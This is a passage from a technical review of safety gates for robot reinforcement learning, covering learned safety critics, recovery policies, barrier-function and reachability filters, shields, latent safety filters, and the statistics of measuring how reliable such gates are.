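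In Recovery RL, a second policy, called the *recovery policy*, takes over. It ignores the task and chooses actions that lower the critic's score until the learner's proposals are acceptable again. Thananjeyan and colleagues built two versions. One is a network trained to output the action with the lowest score. The other learns a model of how the machine moves, uses it to simulate several sequences of actions, and carries out the first action of the sequence with the lowest total score.

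Srinivasan and colleagues' software draws several actions from the learner's own distribution instead of using a separate policy. It discards those whose scores are above the limit and picks from the rest according to the probabilities the learner assigns them. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest score. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) also resample from the learner. In practice, they draw 100 candidates and carry out the one with the lowest score, even if that score is above the limit.

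A search of this kind is simple, but it can find only actions that the learner was already fairly likely to choose. If a half-trained learner always steers between −0.1 and 0.1, taking more samples will never produce the hard turn needed to avoid a wall. A recovery policy can make that turn if it has learned to. Both kinds of fallback use the critic to choose the safer action, so an error in the critic can delay the takeover and also make the fallback choose the wrong action. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that such errors explain why the version with a movement model did much better at extracting a block from among others, since planning several steps ahead seemed to make up for some of them.

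### The critic needs the failures that the gate prevents

A safety critic learns what is unsafe from violations, which the gate is meant to prevent. If the data contain no violations, every cₜ is 0, and a critic that outputs 0 for every action satisfies the update rule perfectly. The gate would then permit every action until the first accident. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that a learner that starts with no data and finds out about failure only by failing must fail at least a few times.

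The problem returns as training succeeds, because violations become rare and the critic gets few new examples of them while the learner keeps changing and reaching new states. A false permit can cause a violation, which the critic then learns from, but a false stop leaves no evidence that the blocked action was safe. In SafeDAgger, by contrast, false permits went uncorrected.

Fallbacks can skew the data in a similar way. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a critic trained only on the behaviour of a safety policy, which may never grasp the bag that the robot is supposed to move. Such a critic learns how well the safety policy avoids failure, but its training data contain hardly any of the task actions that a gate has to judge, such as dragging the bag along the table.

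### Failing on purpose

Recovery RL trains the critic on recorded failures before the learner starts. For the navigation tasks, a simple controller drove the simulated robot from various starting points into the nearest obstacle. For the block tasks, it guided the gripper towards the target block and added random noise near the block, which made toppling likely. The recordings do not have to show the task done well, so they could also come from earlier tasks in which something went wrong.

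Pretraining on these recordings mattered more than what the critic learned later. On the block task, performance fell sharply without pretraining, but fell much less when the critic and recovery policy stopped learning after pretraining. The task's full dataset had 20,000 steps, 363 of which contained a violation. Recovery RL still did well with 1,000 steps, or about 18 violations if the mix was the same, but did clearly worse with fewer.

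Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks: two open navigation tasks, a maze, the same kind of maze seen through a camera, and block extraction with and without a moving obstacle. They compared it with five methods that build safety into the learner's own objective, and with a learner that ignored safety. The main measure was

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

counted over the whole of training. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. The ratio is a convenient summary but can hide a lot of damage, since 99 successes with nine collisions score the same as 19 successes with one. The paper also plots the violations separately, and Recovery RL was among the safest methods on every task. The deliberate failures do not count towards these totals.

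The trial on a physical robot used the da Vinci surgical arm, which is expensive and delicate. The learner had to bring the tip of the arm to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching red 3D-printed obstacles, using overhead camera images of 48 by 64 pixels. Before training, the researchers drove the arm towards the obstacles to collect 6,000 steps, 649 of which contained violations. A separate network, trained on the robot's sensor readings and joint positions, detected collisions. Recovery RL's ratio was three times the next best, but the trial compared it with only two other methods and ran each method only three times. It also did better on a second task, in which the arm had to avoid an invisible zone.

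Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked who was in control when violations happened:

| Task | Offline steps with a violation | Violations with recovery network in control | Violations with recovery planner in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,163 of 10,000 | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from camera images | 3,466 of 20,000 | 72% | 58% |
| Block extraction | 363 of 20,000 | 95% | 98% |
| Block extraction, moving obstacle | 896 of 20,000 | 55% | 27% |
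| Surgical arm, solid obstacles | 649 of 6,000 | 0% | not tested |

A violation under the recovery policy means that the gate fired too late or that the recovery policy did the wrong thing. A violation under the learner is a false permit. In most of the simulated tasks, the gate had usually fired before a violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because a human could take over where a recovery policy is hard to learn. But on the surgical arm, the only real machine in these results, every violation was a false permit, so calling a human would have prevented none of them. The critic was the weak part there, even though it had trained on hundreds of deliberate collisions.

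### Failing where it is cheap

Driving a surgical arm gently into plastic is safe enough, but collecting 649 crashes with a car would be too dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues propose that the learner first practise an easier task where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator or on a slow-moving robot. The critic learns from those failures, and the learner then moves to the real task with the gate in place.

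They tested this on three simulated tasks. A point had to reach a goal past two pits of lava, a four-legged robot had to walk at 0.4 metres per second after practising at 0.3, and a robot hand had to turn a cube further than it had in practice. While learning the new task, the point fell into the lava about 1 per cent of the time. The walking robot fell about 5 per cent of the time, and the same learner without a critic fell about three times as often. The hand dropped the cube less often than with any other method, but an ungated learner became better at turning it.

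For a physical robot, 5 per cent would still be a lot. Learning the new task took 500,000 steps by default, and each walking episode lasted at most 500 steps, so there were at least 1,000 episodes. If the 5 per cent refers to episodes, the robot fell at least 50 times, on top of its falls during practice.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the chance of failure stays below the limit throughout training, provided that the critic is exact, practice covers every state and action in the new task, and every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state. A robot that walks a third faster will probably reach states it never met during practice, and a car already sliding may have no safe action left. The researchers state that they make these assumptions for the proof, not in the experiments.

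A simulator can also restart a robot from just before a fall, which isn't possible on hardware, and this allows a more direct label. *SAC-Loco* (2025), a method for four-legged walking, stores roughly the last 150 observations before each failure. It trains a recovery policy from those states, then runs that policy from each one and labels the state by whether the robot recovered. The critic learns to predict this label, so it estimates whether the recovery policy can still save the robot, which determines when the gate has to act.

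Practising in simulation has a weakness, since real floors and motors behave differently from simulated ones. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which lets a recovery controller intervene during training, also reports only simulated falls and leaves hardware to future work. Its safe region is designed by hand, and the paper warns that the recovery controller can fail.

### Assuming the worst

Bharadhwaj and colleagues do not require recorded failures. Their critic deliberately overestimates risk. Its training loss adds a term to the usual squared error:

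α · ( E[Q(s, a) for recorded actions] − E[Q(s, a) for the learner's current choices] )

Minimising this raises the scores of actions the learner would choose now and lowers those of actions already in the data. If the scores were entries in a table, each one would settle above its usual target by

α · ( π(a|s) / μ(a|s) − 1 )

where π(a|s) is how often the learner would now choose the action in that state, and μ(a|s) is how often the data contain it. Suppose α is 0.05. If the learner has recently come to favour an action, choosing it half the time although it makes up only 5 per cent of the data, the score rises by 0.45. If the learner would choose an action 10 per cent of the time and the data contain it 20 per cent of the time, the score falls by 0.025. The critic is thus pessimistic on average over the learner's choices, but not about every action.

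A pessimistic safety critic suits a gate because it gives the largest penalties to actions the learner has rarely tried. But pessimism only raises the critic's risk estimates where data is scarce, and it adds no information about what causes failures. If the estimates are too high, the learner cannot explore.

The tests covered five simulated tasks: steering a point and a car around traps, pushing a block with a robot arm without toppling it, pushing one without leaving a marked area, and walking on four legs. The walking robot started with a controller that could already stand. With a limit of three failures per hundred episodes, the method reduced failure rates by up to half compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task rewards. Two of the earlier methods also got close to zero failures, but later in training.

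A stricter limit led to fewer failures and slower learning. Even with the limit at zero, there were "quite a few failures" at first, and the failure rate dropped only after about 500 episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute the early failures to the critic's errors at that stage, which their theoretical bound cannot fully account for. A real robot would therefore suffer most of its damage early in training, when a gate is most needed.

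### Using people to mark the edge

A person can often stop the robot before any damage occurs. If the software records that moment as a violation, the critic gets an example of failure without an accident. Feldman and colleagues collected unsafe states this way, though they used them for a distance-based warning system rather than a critic. Good labels depend on the person's foresight and reactions, because stopping the robot too early teaches the critic to forbid safe actions and stopping it too late doesn't prevent the crash.

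People can also demonstrate how to recover from near-failures. *SEVI* (2026) trained a recovery policy on such demonstrations before the learner started. Operators steered the robot by remote control from positions close to failure back to safer ones, recording 150 recoveries for each simulated task and 200 for a real robot that plugged in a USB connector. The operator has to bring the robot near failure but not beyond it, which avoids the expense of broken connectors. However, the policy learns only local corrections near the kinds of failure that people thought to demonstrate, and the method still needs a critic to determine when the policy takes over.

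### A critic that looks a fixed distance ahead

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) replace the discounted chance of a violation at any time with a simpler target, whether the robot will get through the next H steps without falling. This window moves forward with the robot, hence "receding horizon". After each run, the software labels every state by whether a fall followed within H steps. Falls later in the window count for less in training. With a discount of 0.95 per step, a state 25 steps before a fall has a weight of 0.28.

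Ju and colleagues store safe and unsafe examples separately and draw 80 per cent of each training batch from the unsafe ones, so that the critic can still recognise failure as falls become rare. This is a sensible way to reuse old failures, but it inflates the estimated risk. If 1 per cent of all states precede a fall, a state with exactly that risk is labelled unsafe in about four-fifths of its appearances in the batches. The output is therefore better understood as a cautious score than as a probability of staying safe, which is what the paper calls it. Five networks each give a score, and the gate relies on the more pessimistic scores.

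Instead of handing control to another policy, the gate adjusts the learner's action. Following a rule borrowed from control barrier functions, it lets the safety score fall only gradually towards a margin of 0.5. From a score of 0.9, for example, the next score must be at least 0.7, and from 0.4 it must rise to at least 0.45. The correction is

u = u₀ + d · g / (‖g‖² + σ²/λ)

where u₀ is the learner's action, d is how far the predicted next score falls short of the required one, and g is the direction in which a change of action raises the score fastest. The term σ²/λ contains the disagreement between the five networks. If d is zero, the action stays as it is. If the score is 0.1 too low and rises by 0.5 for each unit of action, the gate changes the action by about 0.2.

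The formula takes little computing time. It is also differentiable, so training can account for how the learner's output affects the corrected action and reward the learner for needing smaller corrections. The formula assumes that the score changes linearly with the action, which becomes less accurate for large corrections. Disagreement between the networks also makes the correction smaller, which is odd for a safety mechanism, but with λ at 1,000 this effect matters only where the score hardly responds to the action.

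Ju and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, on flat and uneven ground. They compared it with a standard reinforcement learner trained under varied simulated conditions, and with the same learner plus a neural barrier function, which looks only one step ahead. The new method kept the highest success rate as random pushes became more frequent. Another test, the closest to the behavior of a half-trained learner, added large random errors to the actions. The plain learner soon failed almost every time, while both protected versions failed much less often.

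Of the four look-ahead horizons compared, 25 steps, or half a second, worked best overall. A horizon of 50 steps made the gate too cautious. The paper's list of settings gives a horizon of 5, so it is not entirely clear which horizon produced the main results.

They also compared the critic with SafeFall, an earlier predictor of falls. On flat ground under random pushes, the new critic warned of a fall 30 steps ahead on average, against 12 for SafeFall. It had fewer false permits (8 against 17 per cent) but more false stops (7 against 2 per cent). These error rates are hard to trust because they don't match the reported accuracy. The paper defines false permits as a share of unsafe episodes and false stops as a share of safe ones, so the new critic's accuracy should be at least 92 per cent, but the paper reports 62 per cent.

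The gate was active throughout training, but the paper does not report how often the robot fell during that time. The success rates come from tests of the trained learner, and no physical robot was used. Ju and colleagues suggest that future work refine the critic with data from real robots, which would again require someone to decide how to expose those robots to failure.

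## Filters computed from a model of the machine

A safety critic has to learn from failures, so it protects a new machine least at the start of training. Engineers who know how the machine moves can often identify unsafe actions without those failures. For example, they can calculate a car's stopping distance from its speed and brakes. A *safety filter* can use this kind of knowledge to check each action the learner proposes and replace an unsafe one with a safe one, usually the one closest to the proposed action.

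*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys filters with hard guarantees. Such a filter may block a safe action but never permits an unsafe one. Retraining the learner doesn't affect this guarantee, because the filter depends only on the machine. However, the guarantee holds only to the extent that the filter's model matches the real machine.

### The barrier condition

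A *control barrier function*, h, measures how much safety margin is left. It is positive in safe states, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. With α at 1 per second, a margin of 10 metres may shrink by up to 10 metres per second, a margin of 1 metre by up to 1 metre per second, and a margin of zero not at all. The machine can approach the edge but can't cross it.

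Take a car that is 5 metres from a wall, moving towards it at v = 6 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by up to b = 4 metres per second squared. It needs 6² / (2 × 4) = 4.5 metres to stop, so the margin is

h = distance − v² / 2b = 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 metres

If the car accelerates at a, the distance shrinks by v metres per second and the stopping distance grows by va/b metres per second. The margin therefore changes at the rate

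dh/dt = −v − va/b = −6 − 1.5a

With α at 1 per second, this rate must be at least −0.5, so a can be at most −3.67. If the learner proposes an acceleration of +1, the filter replaces it with −3.67, the nearest value that meets the condition. A proposal of −3.8 would pass unchanged.

A larger α makes the filter intervene later. At α = 10, the same car may brake as gently as −0.67, but it must then brake harder.

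The choice of h matters more. If h were only the distance to the wall, the condition would require −6 ≥ −5, which is false whatever the driver does with the pedals, because acceleration takes time to change the speed. If h also accounts for the stopping distance, the brakes can always meet the condition while the margin is positive. Krasowski and colleagues note that a suitable h is hard to find in general, especially if obstacles move.

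When an action has several components, the filter changes only what the safety condition requires. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses the same correction as Ju and colleagues, but with a barrier function instead of the learned safety score and no term for disagreement between networks. It applies the correction to a robot whose action is its velocity. Suppose this robot is 0.4 metres from a pillar and α is 1. If the learner proposes moving towards the pillar at 1 metre per second and sideways at 0.5, the filter cuts the approach speed to 0.4 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

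### Shields: computed risk in a finite model

A *shield* suits a problem with a limited number of states. Its model lists the probability of each next state for every state and action. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), a toolkit uses this list to compute

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and p(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of ending up in an unsafe state from there. The shield blocks an action if its risk exceeds a limit δ. A safety critic's score can depend on how recklessly the learner behaves later, but this risk assumes the safest possible behaviour after the current action.

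Suppose each step on a slippery floor has a 10 per cent chance of sliding the machine one tile towards a pit of lava. Walking along the edge of the pit has a risk of at least 0.1. One tile further back, a slide only takes the machine to the edge. If the safest behaviour from there fails 2 per cent of the time and nothing else can go wrong, the risk is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. A risk limit of 0.01 permits this step and a limit of 0.001 blocks it, so the stricter limit keeps the machine further from the lava.

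A shield can act before or after the learner chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the learner a list of permitted actions, which requires a learning algorithm that can handle such a list. A post-shield lets the learner choose freely and replaces unsafe choices, which works with any algorithm but may bias what the learner learns. If no action meets the risk limit, the pre-shield permits the ones with the lowest risk.

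The limit applies to each action separately, so risk can add up over a run. A learner that takes 100 steps, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of falling in, has a 63 per cent chance of falling in at some point, even though every step passes a limit of 0.01.

Pranger and Könighofer tested the toolkit in two grid worlds and averaged the results over five training runs. In the first, the learner had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. With shield limits of 0.01 and 0.001, it fell in only a few times and earned high rewards early on. Without a shield, it eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept falling in throughout training. In the second, the learner had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. They set the shield's limit to zero and assumed that the opponent would always make the worst possible move for the learner. The learner soon reached the goal reliably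 with the shield, but without it never learned to avoid the opponent.

The toolkit generates the models for these grid worlds from the games' own definitions, so the tests don't show what happens when a model is wrong. For a robot, somebody would have to write the model. The toolkit also stores every state individually, which limits it to small problems. If each of an arm's six joint angles can take 100 values, the arm has a trillion possible positions, even before speeds or objects are included.

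### Reachability and backup plans

*Reachability analysis* works out from which states the machine can still avoid failure. Let ℓ(s) be the distance from failure in state s, negative once the machine has failed, and f(s, a) the next state after action a. The value of a state is

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max V(f(s, a)) }

where the maximum is over all actions. V is the closest the machine will come to failure if it does its best from now on. For the car at the wall, the best action is full braking, which leaves half a metre, so V is 0.5 and equals the barrier function h. If V is negative, failure is inevitable. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) calls the set of such states the *backward reachable set*.

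The usual reachability filter lets the learner act until V is about to become negative, then switches to the safest action. It interferes less often than a barrier filter but more abruptly. The exact calculation of V uses a grid over the whole state space, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives its practical limit as six continuous state variables. Neural networks can approximate V for more complex machines, but the guarantee no longer holds.

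A *predictive filter* plans at each step instead of computing V for every state in advance. It looks for a sequence of actions that begins as close as possible to the learner's proposed action and ends, within a fixed number of steps, in a state where the machine can stay safe indefinitely. For the car, that state could be standing still in front of the wall. If the filter finds such a sequence, the machine carries out its first action. If not, the machine follows the rest of the sequence from the previous step, so it always has a safe backup.

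Suppose the predictive filter decides every tenth of a second. If the car accelerates at +1 for one step, it will be 4.40 metres from the wall and need 4.65 metres to stop, so no backup plan exists. The action closest to +1 that leaves enough room to stop is −0.65, followed by full braking. The barrier filter with α at 1 required −3.67 in the same situation because it limits how fast the margin shrinks.

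### What the guarantees assume

The assumptions differ between the four kinds of filter:

| Filter | Model | Disturbances | Sensing | Control rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | Equations of motion and a margin the actuators can maintain | None, or within a known bound | Accurate state | Fast enough to approximate continuous control |
| Shield | All states and transition probabilities | Correct probabilities, or a worst-case opponent | Each observation matched to the right state | One decision per step of the model |
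| Reachability | Equations of motion, solved over the whole state space | None, or within a known bound | Accurate state | As in the equations |
| Predictive filter | Equations of motion and a state where the machine can stay safe | None, or within a known bound | Accurate state, or a bounded error | Plan ready before the next action is due |

Small errors can break these guarantees. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3.5 metres per second squared, it needs 5.14 metres to stop. The barrier filter still computes a margin of half a metre, but the car hits the wall at about 1 metre per second. The car also hits the wall on a dry road if the distance sensor reads more than half a metre too long.

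The control rate matters because the barrier condition constrains the margin only when the filter checks it. With α at 1, the filter permits an acceleration of +1 when the car is 12 metres from the wall. If the next check comes a second later, the car is by then 5.5 metres from the wall, moving at 7 metres per second, and needs 6.1 metres to stop. Yang and colleagues prove that the condition carries over to discrete steps with an error that shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter, and they consider steps of up to about a hundredth of a second typical. Their proof assumes that the machine reaches the commanded velocity instantly, which a car cannot do.

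Engineers can allow for uncertainty by assuming the worst case. If they assume the car can brake at only 3.5 metres per second squared, it starts slowing earlier on dry roads as well as wet ones. Each allowance causes more false stops. Data from the machine can narrow the allowance, but a hard guarantee is generally impossible if a disturbance has no known bound.

In traffic, even a perfect model can't rule out every collision, because another driver may run into a stationary car. Krasowski and colleagues note that in practice the safety requirement is often weaker, and unavoidable accidents caused by others do not count as violations.

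### Latent safety filters: a learned model in place of equations

These filters don't suit an arm that has to lift an open bag of sweets, because nobody has good equations for how the sweets slide about inside. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replace the equations with a *world model*, a network that learns from recordings to predict the effect of each action. It works with a compressed version of the camera images, the *latent state* z, so the result is a *latent safety filter*. Building and using one takes four steps:

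1. Record the robot in action, including some failures, and train the world model on the recordings.
2. Label the images that show a failure and train a classifier ℓ(z) to give them negative values.
3. Compute V(z) by reinforcement learning inside the world model, so that further failures happen only in its predictions.
4. On the robot, predict the state that the proposed action leads to. If its V is at or below a small positive threshold, carry out the safest action instead.

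Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car with one obstacle, for which they could compute the exact answer. The latent filter's fallback avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states from which avoiding it was possible, while a learned fallback that knew the car's exact position avoided it from 246. When the recordings contained no right turns, the filter treated states from which only a right turn could save the car as unsafe. This error caused false stops, but gaps in the recordings can also cause false permits, because the filter can't protect against an outcome the world model doesn't predict.

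In a simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36 to 20 per cent over 50 runs. A safety critic trained in the same world model reduced it to 28 per cent. A stricter limit brought the critic's figure down to 22 per cent, but the critic then prevented the arm from finishing the task in 70 per cent of runs.

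For the real arm and the bag of sweets, the team recorded 1,000 runs of random movements, 150 lifts without a spill and 150 with one. A poorly trained policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were of a single sweet. A well-trained policy lost one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. The filter also prevented spills from bags of the same sweets in other colours, but failed with two kinds of M&Ms, whose bags were stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the world model could not predict how the new bags would move.

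They acknowledge that their implementation has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and V can all be wrong. On hardware, the filter screened the actions of a human operator and of policies that had finished training. A learner that is still exploring would probably reach more states that the recordings don't cover. The filter must also be recomputed for each new kind of failure. *AnySafe* (2025) addresses this by training one filter for many possible failures, so an operator can specify what to avoid by supplying an image of it.

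### Which action the learner should learn from

When the filter at the wall replaces +1 with −3.67, it is not obvious which of the two belongs in the learner's record of that step, next to the reward. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options:

| Option | Action in the record | Reward in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | +1 | The reward received |
| Proposed action with penalty | +1 | The reward received minus a penalty |
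| Executed action | −3.67 | The reward received |
| Both | +1 and −3.67, in separate records | With the penalty for +1, without it for −3.67 |

With the first option, the learner finds that proposing +1 in front of a wall brings the car to a gentle stop, which is true as long as the filter is running. With the third, it learns how the car actually responds to braking, but from an action it didn't choose. Off-policy algorithms can handle this because they can learn from actions chosen by another policy, but on-policy algorithms may not be able to, because they assume that the data come from the current policy. The penalty gives the learner a reason to stop proposing unsafe actions.

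The replacement rule also affects what the learner experiences. If the filter always picks the nearest safe action, every proposal above −3.67 becomes exactly −3.67, and the learner gets little experience of other actions near the wall. Replacing unsafe proposals with random safe actions spreads its experience more evenly but makes its behaviour more erratic.

In simulations of a pendulum and a quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues found that all the provably safe methods prevented violations. Replacing unsafe actions outright gave the best average results across five learning algorithms, ahead of choosing the nearest safe action. Adding a penalty for triggering the filter improved training further. Both tasks are small control problems, so the ranking may not hold for a walking robot or a car.

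### Learners that rely on the filter

CBF-RL shows what can happen when a learner trains behind a filter and then has to manage without it. Yang and colleagues trained learners to steer a simulated point past obstacles to a goal, with a barrier filter, with a penalty for actions that broke the barrier condition or differed from the filtered ones, with both, or with neither. They then tested each learner in 1,000 random layouts:

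| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Once the filter was removed, the learner trained with the filter but no penalty did worse than the one trained with no protection. It had presumably learned to head for the goal and rely on the filter to avoid the obstacles. Adding the penalty solved most of this problem.

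Yang and colleagues present the filter and the penalty as complementary, and report that the filter prevented violations during training. But when the trained learner ran without a filter, nearly all of the benefit came from the penalty. Adding the filter during training raised success by only 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance, and by about 4 points when the simulation included random disturbances.

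They also trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in simulation and then ran the policy on the real robot without a filter, because noisy estimates of the robot's position make the filter hard to use on hardware. In training, one barrier function kept the robot's body away from obstacles and another kept the swinging foot from hitting the next stair. The real robot avoided obstacles even when commanded to walk into them. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, which a policy trained without the barrier functions could not do.

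The demonstrations are impressive, but Yang and colleagues do not report how many attempts the real robot made or how often it failed. The barrier functions treat the humanoid as a moving point or a single foot, so they would not guarantee that it stays upright even with the filter running. Without the filter, the robot has no guarantee, and the best learner in the simpler navigation task failed about 7 per cent of the time.

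### The proof that filtering need not cost performance

If the filter stays on, reliance on it matters much less, but the filter might still keep the learner away from the best way of doing the task. Oh and colleagues prove that this need not happen if the filter is perfect, meaning it changes an action only when the action could take the machine out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever.

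The proof treats the filter as part of the learner's environment. The learner can propose any action, but the machine carries out only safe ones. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so the learner can still take any of them by proposing it. The best result it can achieve with the filter is therefore the best result achievable with safe actions. A learning algorithm that would find the best policy in an ordinary problem will find the best safe policy here, and the machine stays safe throughout training.

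The proof assumes that every run starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the machine, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. The learner's records contain the proposed action, and the same filter has to run after training. The safe set must also exist. If a gust could be arbitrarily strong, even with a tiny probability, a drone might have no state in which it is certain to stay safe.

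Few real filters are perfect in this sense. At 6 metres per second, the barrier filter with α = 1 blocks an acceleration of +1 anywhere within 12 metres of the wall, while a perfect filter that decides every tenth of a second would permit it until about 5.3 metres from the wall. If the learner's reward depends on speed, the barrier filter reduces the reward the learner can get. The proof also covers only final performance, not how long the learner takes to reach it.

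Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In one task, the car had to reach a goal past four pillars. In the other, it had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. They trained a fallback policy and a network that estimates V, and used them in two filters. The first used the estimate directly. The second simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and permitted the action only if the car stopped safely.

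Over five training runs per task, the second filter had no violations. The first had some, though fewer than the unfiltered learner or an older method that limits average violations. Both filtered learners performed at least as well as the unfiltered one, and on the circle the learner with the second filter learned faster and drove better. These results agree with the theory, but the simulation is the easiest case for the second filter because it can predict the car's movements with the simulator itself.

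The absence of violations also applies only to task training. Before that, the fallback trained for 2 million steps in the simulator, while the study compared violations over 100,000 to 150,000 steps of task training. On a real car, an engineer would need a good simulator for the fallback's training or a way to survive the crashes.

### Filters on real machines that are still learning

None of the new experiments described above used a filter on a physical machine while it was learning. Nakamura and colleagues' arm ran policies that had already been trained, the humanoid learned in simulation, and the other tests took place entirely in simulators.

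Krasowski and colleagues identified 47 works on provably safe reinforcement learning and marked only a handful as including physical experiments, some with quadrotors and robot arms. Their survey doesn't record whether those machines were still learning or running finished policies. It lists two of the quadrotor studies, from 2014 and 2019, as using reachability filters for movement along a single axis, a problem small enough to calculate exactly. According to Oh and colleagues, the 2014 study, by Akametalu and colleagues, also treated the unknown part of the machine's dynamics as a disturbance and learned it from data, so the filter could become less strict as the model improved.

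## How reliable the gates have been shown to be

Researchers who call a gate safe may have measured any of four things.

1. *Error rates*: how often the gate makes a false permit or a false stop.
2. *Warning time*: how long before the harm the gate fires. The fallback needs some of this time to take over and recover.
3. *Harm during training*: the crashes, falls and broken objects that occur while the learner practises behind the gate.
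4. *Finished performance*: how well the learner does alone once training is over.

Only the third directly measures whether the gate protected the machine, and a good result on one of the four is weak evidence of a good result on the others. For example, ThriftyDAgger trained the best learner of all the methods on the ring task, yet 10 of its 86 training episodes failed.

Papers differ in what they count as a detected failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* counts a failure as detected if the warning comes at any step of the failed run, so even an accidental alarm in the first second counts. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* requires a score above the threshold at or after the moment a human annotator marked as the start of the failure. This excludes accidental early alarms but still counts very late ones. Both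 studies run their detectors on recordings, so neither tests whether a takeover would have helped.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a more informative figure, the delay between the start of a failure and the alarm. At one setting, its monitor caught 99 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 3 per cent of successful episodes, but the median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began. That may be soon enough to save the task, but it is too late if the failure is a collision.

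### Which study measured what

The table shows where each of the main studies took each measurement. A dash means the study did not report that measurement or gave only isolated examples.

| Gate | Error rates | Warning time | Harm during training | Finished performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | – | – | – | Simulation |
| EnsembleDAgger | – | – | Simulation | Simulation |
| HG-DAgger | Simulated road | – | – | Simulation, real car |
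| ThriftyDAgger | – | – | Simulation (failed tasks) | Simulation, surgical robot |
| AIM | – | – | – | Simulation |
| Diff-DAgger | Simulation | – | – | Simulation, real arm |
| MoE-DAgger | Real arm | Real arm | – | Real arm |
| Reward-DAgger | Simulation, real arm | Simulation, real arm | – | Real arm |
| TimelyDAgger | Simulation | Simulation | – | Simulation, real robot |
| SAFE (finished policies only) | Simulation, real arm | Simulation | – | – |
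| FIPER (finished policies only) | Simulation, real robots | Simulation, real robots | – | – |
| Recovery RL | Partly: who was in control at each violation | – | Simulation, surgical robot | – |
| Bharadhwaj and colleagues' critic | – | – | Simulation | Simulation |
| Ju and colleagues' critic | Simulation | Simulation | – | Simulation |
| CBF-RL | – | – | Simulation | Simulation, real humanoid |
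| Oh and colleagues' filters | – | – | Simulation | Simulation |

No row of the table is complete. Most of the studies measured performance after training, which is what robotics researchers usually compete on. Far fewer counted harm during training, which the gates are meant to prevent. Of the studies in the table, only Recovery RL counted it on a physical machine that was still learning, and each violation happened after the gate had failed to fire.

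The most careful measurements of error rates and warning time come largely from recordings or from policies that had finished training. They are useful, but a half-trained learner visits different states and fails in different ways.

### No failures in 30 runs

Menda and colleagues repeated a six-round training process 30 times on the simulated pendulum, and the doubt rule had no failures. This is one of the cleanest safety results for a learned gate.

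If a run fails with probability p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 30 this gives 9.5 per cent. A gate that let the pendulum fail in one training run out of eleven, on average, would still have about a 6 per cent chance of producing 30 clean runs.

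It is safer to count the 30 repetitions as the trials than the individual trajectories, of which there were about 180, one from each of the six rounds in a repetition. The six trajectories within a repetition come from successive versions of the same learner, trained on mostly the same data, so a repetition that starts with a badly placed first trajectory may stay worse throughout. If the trajectories were independent, the bound would fall to 1.7 per cent per trajectory.

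Lowering the bound to 1 per cent takes about 300 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. That many runs would take a few hours on a simulated pendulum but would be infeasible on most robots. The surgical study's tests on the real robot used 20 successful runs for each task and 10 failed runs for each type of failure. A detector that scored perfectly on those runs could still miss up to 26 per cent of failures of a given type and raise false alarms in up to 14 per cent of successful runs.

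With so few runs, the published figures are also very imprecise. The best robot monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* had an area under the curve of 0.84, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.64 to 1.00, so it might separate failures from successes perfectly or only moderately better than guessing would.

Comparing two gates takes even more runs than testing one. Suppose 5 per cent of runs fail with one gate and 2.5 per cent fail with another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, an experimenter needs about 900 runs with each gate. Most real-robot comparisons in this field use between 10 and 100.

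### A kilometre without a collision

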